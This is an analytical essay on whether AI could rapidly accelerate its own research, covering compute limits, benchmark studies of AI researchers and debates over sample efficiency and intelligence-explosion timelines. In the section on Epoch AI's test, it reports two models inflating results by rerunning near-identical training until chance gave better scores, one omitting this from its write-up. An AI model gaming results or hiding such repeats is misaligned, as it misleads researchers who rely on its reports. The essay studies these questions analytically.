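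A similar limit applies to writing code. A reader commenting on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa explained that if a team spends half its time on essential work other than coding, faster coding can at most double the amount of code it writes. Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in the code its staff add to their projects. Either the other work took no more than an eighth of their time, or some of the new code is code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In the second case, research has sped up less than code output has.

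The model follows one line of work at a time. A company could give 100 AI researchers a project each, but it would then need chips for 100 experiments at once.

### Whether limited compute would stop the acceleration

Lambert thinks compute will be a serious constraint. He says all the leading companies are short of it and use most of what they have on fairly predictable improvements to the next model, so they are unlikely to give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth. He also argues that progress cannot become self-reinforcing because it has recently depended too much on growing compute.

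A rough calculation supports him. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models grew about threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research effort and staff for one third, total effort went through about 1.66 doublings a year and efficiency about 1.59. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an r of about 0.96. But if AI systems multiply the staff while compute stays the same, only the third of the effort that comes from staff grows. The effective r then falls to about 0.3, and each improvement takes longer than the last.

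The main weakness of this calculation is that its shares come from a period when skilled people were scarce. Nobody knows whether those shares would still apply if a company had a million AI researchers. Extra thinking might help very little while everyone waited for chips, or it might reveal ways to learn the same things from much smaller experiments. OpenAI also benefits from outside research that its budget doesn't include, which makes r harder to estimate.

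Better software also reduces the need for chips. If training becomes three times as efficient, the same chips can train three times as many models of a given ability. This helps less when researchers need to test ideas on the largest models, because those keep growing. But some discoveries made on small models also work on large ones. Muon, a method for updating a network's weights, came from the NanoGPT speedrun, and developers have since used it to train much larger models.

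In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a related argument for fast progress. He says most advances come from making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which requires a lot of engineering and few radical ideas. He thinks there is a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, AI that is not yet creative can still speed up a large part of research. However, making systems larger also takes compute, so his argument is a weaker answer to Lambert's.

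Limited compute seems more likely to reduce the acceleration than to prevent it. In the research-cycle model, a threefold or fourfold speed-up requires only that AI systems choose experiments somewhat better, while a hundredfold speed-up would require experiments to become nearly irrelevant. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing how much they discover.

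### Tests of AI as a researcher

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent human-designed method they had never seen. SDPO has a language model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

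On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, that figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention its repeats in its write-up. AlphaZero couldn't have inflated its results this way, because playing another game of Go doesn't undo a loss.

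The test is demanding because SDPO is a published success and many human projects fail. A human team with the same task and budget might not have matched it either, and Owen and Bye's summary includes no human baseline. Still, models with prior knowledge of SDPO also struggled. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several negative experiments. So the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

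In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and separate credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

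The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas similar to the researchers' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers found many of the problems the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

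The graders could have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two papers are also a small sample, though a run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness had nearly all the same problems. The agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so agents that thought 100 times faster would probably have produced the same poor papers sooner.

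These results count against the claim that AI could already run the whole research process, but they don't refute Yudkowsky. His firm prediction is about AI well above the best human scientists, and he is less sure about less capable AI.

### Where AI already speeds up research

AI agents do much better when a computer can score their work. One Anthropic test measures how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. According to Clark, a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

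In a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds, the human record is 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect gave agents a starting program that needed 3,290. Fable 5 got this down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. All the techniques that worked resembled existing methods, and no agent found a fundamentally new one.

People working with AI can also get more done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they made a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

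The largest figures come from AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. This doesn't mean research is going three or four times as fast, because the agents may do mostly the easier parts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks during 2026 but rarely used them for high-level planning. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, though OpenAI's compute had grown too.

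In a July 2026 post, METR proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress. The budget covers the cost of experiments as well as labour. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. This is because they quickly find the easy improvements and then run out of ideas, so two agents don't achieve twice as much as one.

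For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The agents' horizons, meaning the budgets beyond which a person is better value, ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At the top of that range, an agent can match about 19 hours of human work on this problem. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. The estimate of human effort relies partly on interviews with only two contestants. METR's best agents were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and newer models could have longer horizons.

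### How much warning there would be

AlphaZero's training time greatly overstates how quickly AI could recursively improve itself. It leaves out the years people spent finding the method. AlphaZero also learned a game in which practice was easy and the score was always correct, and AI research as a whole has neither advantage.

But some parts of AI research come close, and AI has improved at them very quickly. On Anthropic's test, it went from 2.9 to 52 times in 11 months. AlphaZero is also a good reason not to expect progress on such tasks to slow when AI reaches the level of the best people.

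A much smaller acceleration than foom could still leave society with too little time to respond. If AI research goes three times as fast, a safety law that takes 18 months to pass will come after four and a half years of progress at the old pace. This could happen while people still choose the research questions. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

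People outside the companies may also find it hard to tell how fast research is going. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access to internal information, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Even with full access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

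## Does slow learning from data hold back a takeoff?

A shortage of data could slow AI research, as could limits on chips and experiments. Language models are trained on tens of thousands of times more words than a person takes in by adulthood, and companies still hire hundreds of experts to teach them a single professional skill. If AI systems keep needing this much data, they may take decades to learn most jobs. But people learn those jobs from far less, so a better method must be possible, and someone could find it at any time.

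### Opposite forecasts from one premise

Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard both think that current AI lacks whatever lets people learn from so little. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, reasons like this:

1. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated everywhere, and it starts out random.
2. The algorithm has to be simple enough for a small genome to specify, yet the same brain design has come up with farming, science and rockets.
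3. So intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models don't have and which researchers will eventually find.
4. The core needs very little computation. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train an AI system to human level from scratch, then run it at human speed.
5. Once AI of this kind does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) takes perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work and no more than two years of calendar time.

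On this view, takeoff is sudden even without recursive improvement. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled player but then needed little extra work to go far beyond it.

Step 4 is about compute, and it doesn't follow from how little data people need. Byrnes said in a LessWrong comment that he bases it mainly on his view of what the brain computes. He expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, had 540 billion weights and 780 billion training tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A thousandth of that is 400 times less than Carlsmith's central figure for 30 years of a brain's work. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain does only about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, just below Carlsmith's main range,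 or the AI system has to learn with less computation than a brain uses. Either is possible, but if the missing algorithm needed 10^26 FLOP, people would still be the more efficient learners, and only a few companies could train the AI.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, counts experience instead. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little new data, and uses StarCraft II to show how far AI is from having it. Bouchard says AlphaStar needed 60,000 years of self-play, while a professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice. By those figures, people learn more than 2,500 times faster. Both totals are too high, since each AlphaStar agent played for about 1,100 years and nobody practises StarCraft for 23 years. The two errors partly cancel out, and R for one agent is closer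 to 1,000.

Bouchard then argues that developers can't make up for such a ratio with more data and chips. Reinforcement learning would soon need more electricity than the world generates. Data are missing for many skills, because hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations. And a system that needs thousands of times more examples than a person will always be out of date when the task changes. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists data efficiency alongside five other problems that researchers would have to solve: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability.

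From this, Bouchard puts the chance of human-level AI before the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. That is surprisingly confident for someone who also says that nobody can predict progress in basic science. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers will solve all six problems within 60 years. If one discovery would solve them all, and it is equally likely to come in any year, the chance that it comes within seven years is about 8%. If the problems need six independent discoveries, the chance of making them all in that time is only about 1 in 7,000. So Bouchard's forecast depends on the problems being mostly separate. I expect at least some of them to be solved together, since an AI system that could learn a new skill from a few examples would probably also generalise better.

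One of Bouchard's premises is now out of date. In 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) has since reported that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem that had been open for 167 years.

Byrnes had cited the Riemann hypothesis, which stayed open despite a million-dollar prize, in reply to the objection that someone would already have found a much better AI algorithm if one existed. The proof doesn't weaken that argument, because the problem did stay open for a very long time. But it does count against his prediction that language models would only ever help researchers the way ordinary software tools do.

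The two forecasts can be partly reconciled, since a sudden takeoff could follow a long wait. Byrnes has said that he and Bouchard seem to be saying much the same thing about the missing algorithm, and his guess for human-level AI was 5 to 25 years. We can infer from how little data people need that a better method exists, but not how long the search for it will take or how much compute it will use.

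### Paying for efficiency with compute

The LessWrong post on the sample efficiency gap rejects both conclusions. Its premises are that most of the gap comes from differences in prior knowledge and that known methods could close most of the rest, though usually by doing more computation for each example.

One of its examples is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which developers find pairs of related documents in their training text, train a model to write the second document of a pair from the first, and use that model to write new documents. In tests, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought, but finding the pairs and writing the new documents uses compute.

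Some methods save both. Language models trained on computer-generated grid patterns before any text then learn from text about 1.5 times as fast. The post predicts that easy gains like this will run out. It concludes that training human-level AI will probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer graphics card can supply, so regulating large data centres would still be worthwhile. It also concludes that Bouchard is wrong to think some major ingredient is missing.

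I find the post convincing about known methods, but a survey of those can't rule out one that nobody has found. Byrnes replies that brains differ from language models in many ways besides size. For example, brains never stop learning, and they don't learn by copying text word for word. The post weakens his case by removing much of the gap he might have pointed to, but his estimate of the brain's compute never depended on that gap.

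### Patel's question and his later answer

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the gap between how efficiently AI systems and humans learn is real and enormous. In June 2026, he argued that it need not prevent automation, because companies can spread the cost of training over many copies. This is an argument about cost, although his evidence for the gap is about experience. It works best for common tasks, which companies can afford to train for in advance. Patel was less sure about jobs full of unfamiliar problems, and said he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

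For those jobs, AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers make learning more efficient. Patel left open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could solve the remaining research problems.

Half a year earlier, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had called it very implausible that automated researchers would find the algorithm for general intelligence while lacking the learning abilities of a child. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each laboratory's slides.

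By November 2026, Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. AI systems had just solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. He argues that AI research needs those abilities even less than mathematics does, because a company mainly cares whether a new method improves its models and doesn't need a theory of why it does.

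Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It combined ideas that researchers had already published, and one AI researcher he knows thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. An AI system that can draw on the whole literature and keeps trying combinations might find many more such designs.

This is a plausible answer to his question, and it doesn't require AI to learn as efficiently as people. The weak part is the step from mathematics to AI research. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing a training method takes expensive experiments with noisy results. Models also did poorly at inventing a training method in Epoch AI's test.

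### How an automated laboratory could get around the shortage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed case that data would slow a takeoff without stopping it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper considers an explosion driven by recursive improvement in software alone, inside data centres whose stock of chips hardly grows. It looks for data problems before, during and after the explosion.

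Forethought is most worried about the stage before the explosion. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but much less data on skills such as choosing which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, companies may have to build practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, which could cause a significant delay.

Once AI systems can do the research, their first job would be to find a learning algorithm that needs far less data. They would develop it on digital tasks, so it might not work on messy real-world ones. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was developed for text and now handles images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but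 people also use it to do string theory.

An AI company could also test for transfer, which evolution never did. It could develop a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then see how quickly the algorithm learns *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. If the algorithm learned them all quickly, it would seem more likely to learn real jobs quickly too.

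This argument doesn't show that efficiency would transfer between fields, which Forethought's plan requires. AlphaZero's method and the transformer work in many fields, but they need a great deal of data in each one. Efficiency often comes from priors that suit a particular field. EMPA, for example, learned new games about as fast as people did because its designers had built in assumptions that were true of those games. The human brain is the only clear example of a learner that is both general and efficient. It shows that such an algorithm can exist, but not that one developed on code would be general and efficient.

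### The paradigm tax

Forethought expects AI researchers to face a "paradigm tax" during the explosion, meaning they will be less capable with the new techniques they invent. Today's models understand the transformer so well because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material, so AI systems that match people on existing techniques could fall behind them on the new ones.

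Adding the inventor's own paper to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, because the model would still need to see the idea in many different settings. AI systems could write thousands of examples, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Claude Fable 5.1's failure with SDPO, a recent method it already knew about, is a little evidence that slow learning from data does hold models back.

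A second slowdown comes from the limited quality of the expert examples that companies buy. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they have to produce better examples than anyone has ever made. Forethought thinks this is possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but it will take more work than copying people.

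Forethought is less worried about the amount of data. Better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

Forethought concedes that some improvements may work only in ever larger training runs. If half of past progress depended on training runs getting larger, r in the economists' model of research would be half as large. An r of 1.5 would then fall to 0.75, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Forethought counts this as a shortage of compute, because it would happen however much data there was.

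### When a handicap leaves the acceleration intact

Forethought gives an example in which AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make both steps take 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

A longer series shows what this depends on. Suppose that four equal improvements would take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months without any data problems. (The numbers are invented.)

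| Improvement | No handicap | 50% longer each time | 3 months longer each time | Handicap doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Second | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Total, in months | 15 | 22.5 | 27 | 48 |

Multiplying every step by 1.5 leaves the acceleration as it was. Adding a fixed delay of three months to every step limits the acceleration, because no step can then take less than three months, however good the AI becomes. Collecting data from the real world could add such a delay if each improvement needed newly collected data. In the last column, the handicap multiplies the first step by 1.5, the second by 3, the third by 6 and the fourth by 12, which cancels the acceleration completely.

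Forethought's conclusion therefore holds only if the handicap multiplies each step by roughly the same factor. In this series, the handicap could grow somewhat, as long as it less than doubled from one step to the next. Forethought expects a constant factor because no new technique comes with a human-written corpus, so the second technique is at no greater disadvantage than the first. It also thinks the handicap could disappear once AI systems learn well from little data. They could then read everything about a new idea and practise it in thousands of copies, while people would have had little time to gain experience with it.

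The factor could also grow, because later techniques will build on earlier ones that no person ever explained, and each may be further from anything in the human corpus. A reader of Forethought's newsletter made the related objection that good researchers must learn from few examples to keep their judgement up to date as the field changes. If so, acceleration might be impossible until AI is about as sample-efficient as people, which means AI systems would already need the better learning algorithm they were supposed to find.

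The first column is also an assumption. Forethought argues only that anyone who expected acceleration before considering data should still expect it afterwards. Whether to expect it in the first place is a separate dispute, and Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that it rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

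### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that sample efficiency is the wrong thing to worry about, because AI gets good at what it can practise and most skills give it nothing to practise on. The internet holds an enormous amount of finished code, but for skills like raising money for a company or negotiating with a militia, it mostly has descriptions and advice rather than records of people doing them. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Without relevant data, he says, even a learner that needs a thousand times less data can't make progress.

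Simulations wouldn't solve this, in his view. AI systems in a data centre couldn't tell whether they were improving at a skill they had never seen in use. Even in coding, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Other information, such as whether customers will want a product, doesn't exist until people act. Reed spends weeks planning for a twelve-hour board game, and his plans are useless within minutes because the other players do things he hadn't imagined.

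The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an isolated AI system to keep improving on its tests without gaining the abilities they were supposed to measure. Superintelligence outside coding could then come only after companies had put AI to work throughout the economy.

This is a good argument against the idea that AI will be able to do everything when it is deployed, but a weaker one against the idea that it will be able to learn quickly by then. A new human negotiator doesn't have a database of past negotiations either, and learns on the job from a few dozen. Suppose a company can arrange 100 real negotiations a week for its AI (another invented figure). A learner that needs 50,000 of them will be ready in almost ten years, while one that needs 50 will be ready within a week. The company starts with no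 data in both cases, so the difference comes almost entirely from sample efficiency.

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. Getting permission could be the bigger obstacle, because a company's private data may be its main advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI developer could train a separate model for each company and promise not to use the data elsewhere. It expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

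Some firms might still hold out for a better price. In Forethought's example, three sandwich companies make $1 each. If all three sell their data, their profits rise to $9 in total, or $3 each. But if only two sell, the third can make $4, so each has a reason to wait for the others to sell.

Reed anticipated the reply about learning on the job, and he doubts that AI researchers could judge a learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a similar objection by listing tests that don't need the outside economy, such as how fast an AI system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel also points to a study he helped fund, which found that better data had contributed more to pretraining progress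 since 2019 than better network designs. Most of that improvement came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

Those tests are harder to pass without real learning ability than an ordinary exam is. But the study of pretraining offers little evidence about skills that aren't recorded in text, which are the ones Reed has in mind. His case is strongest where results arrive slowly, as with a new company or a new drug, because running more attempts at once doesn't shorten the wait. Reed also told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI needs data to master AI research itself, so the intelligence explosion would be slower from the start.

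### What fast learning in context changes

In 2026, language models began to learn small new tasks about as quickly as people, at least when the material stays in their input. On the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used roughly half as many actions as the human baseline.

This is the biggest problem for Bouchard, who defines general intelligence as fast learning and says that current AI learns incredibly slowly. Some kinds of AI learning are no longer that slow. Bouchard could reply that the games are simple and that in-context learning doesn't last. Both limits are real, but they are a much smaller problem than a 2,500-fold gap in every kind of learning.

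The results weaken Byrnes's claim that language models lack the core of intelligence altogether. His own test is far harder than a short game, since it requires an AI system to found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. The results don't support his guess about one graphics card, because the models that learn so quickly are among the most expensive ever trained. Their expense fits better with the LessWrong post's prediction that good priors and plenty of compute will close much of the gap. That prediction still has to be squared with the fact that models need so many examples when training changes their weights.

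The results make Forethought's plan more believable, because Forethought expects in-context learning to be one of the ways AI becomes as sample-efficient as people. A model that could learn a new technique from a long explanation in its input would face less of the paradigm tax. Patel still named quick mastery of new video games as a key human advantage in November 2026, two months after Astra's result. He may have meant ordinary commercial games, which are longer and faster than ARC's puzzles. Erdil expects it to take until 2027 for AI to be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games.

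Reed's argument changes least. Astra did well on private games it hadn't seen, which counts against the idea that AI is good only at what it has practised, though Astra may have trained on similar puzzles. But a computer can run those games thousands of times and score every move exactly. A better test of his claim would be to give a model and several new employees the same unfamiliar job, with real customers, and count how many attempts each needed to do it well.
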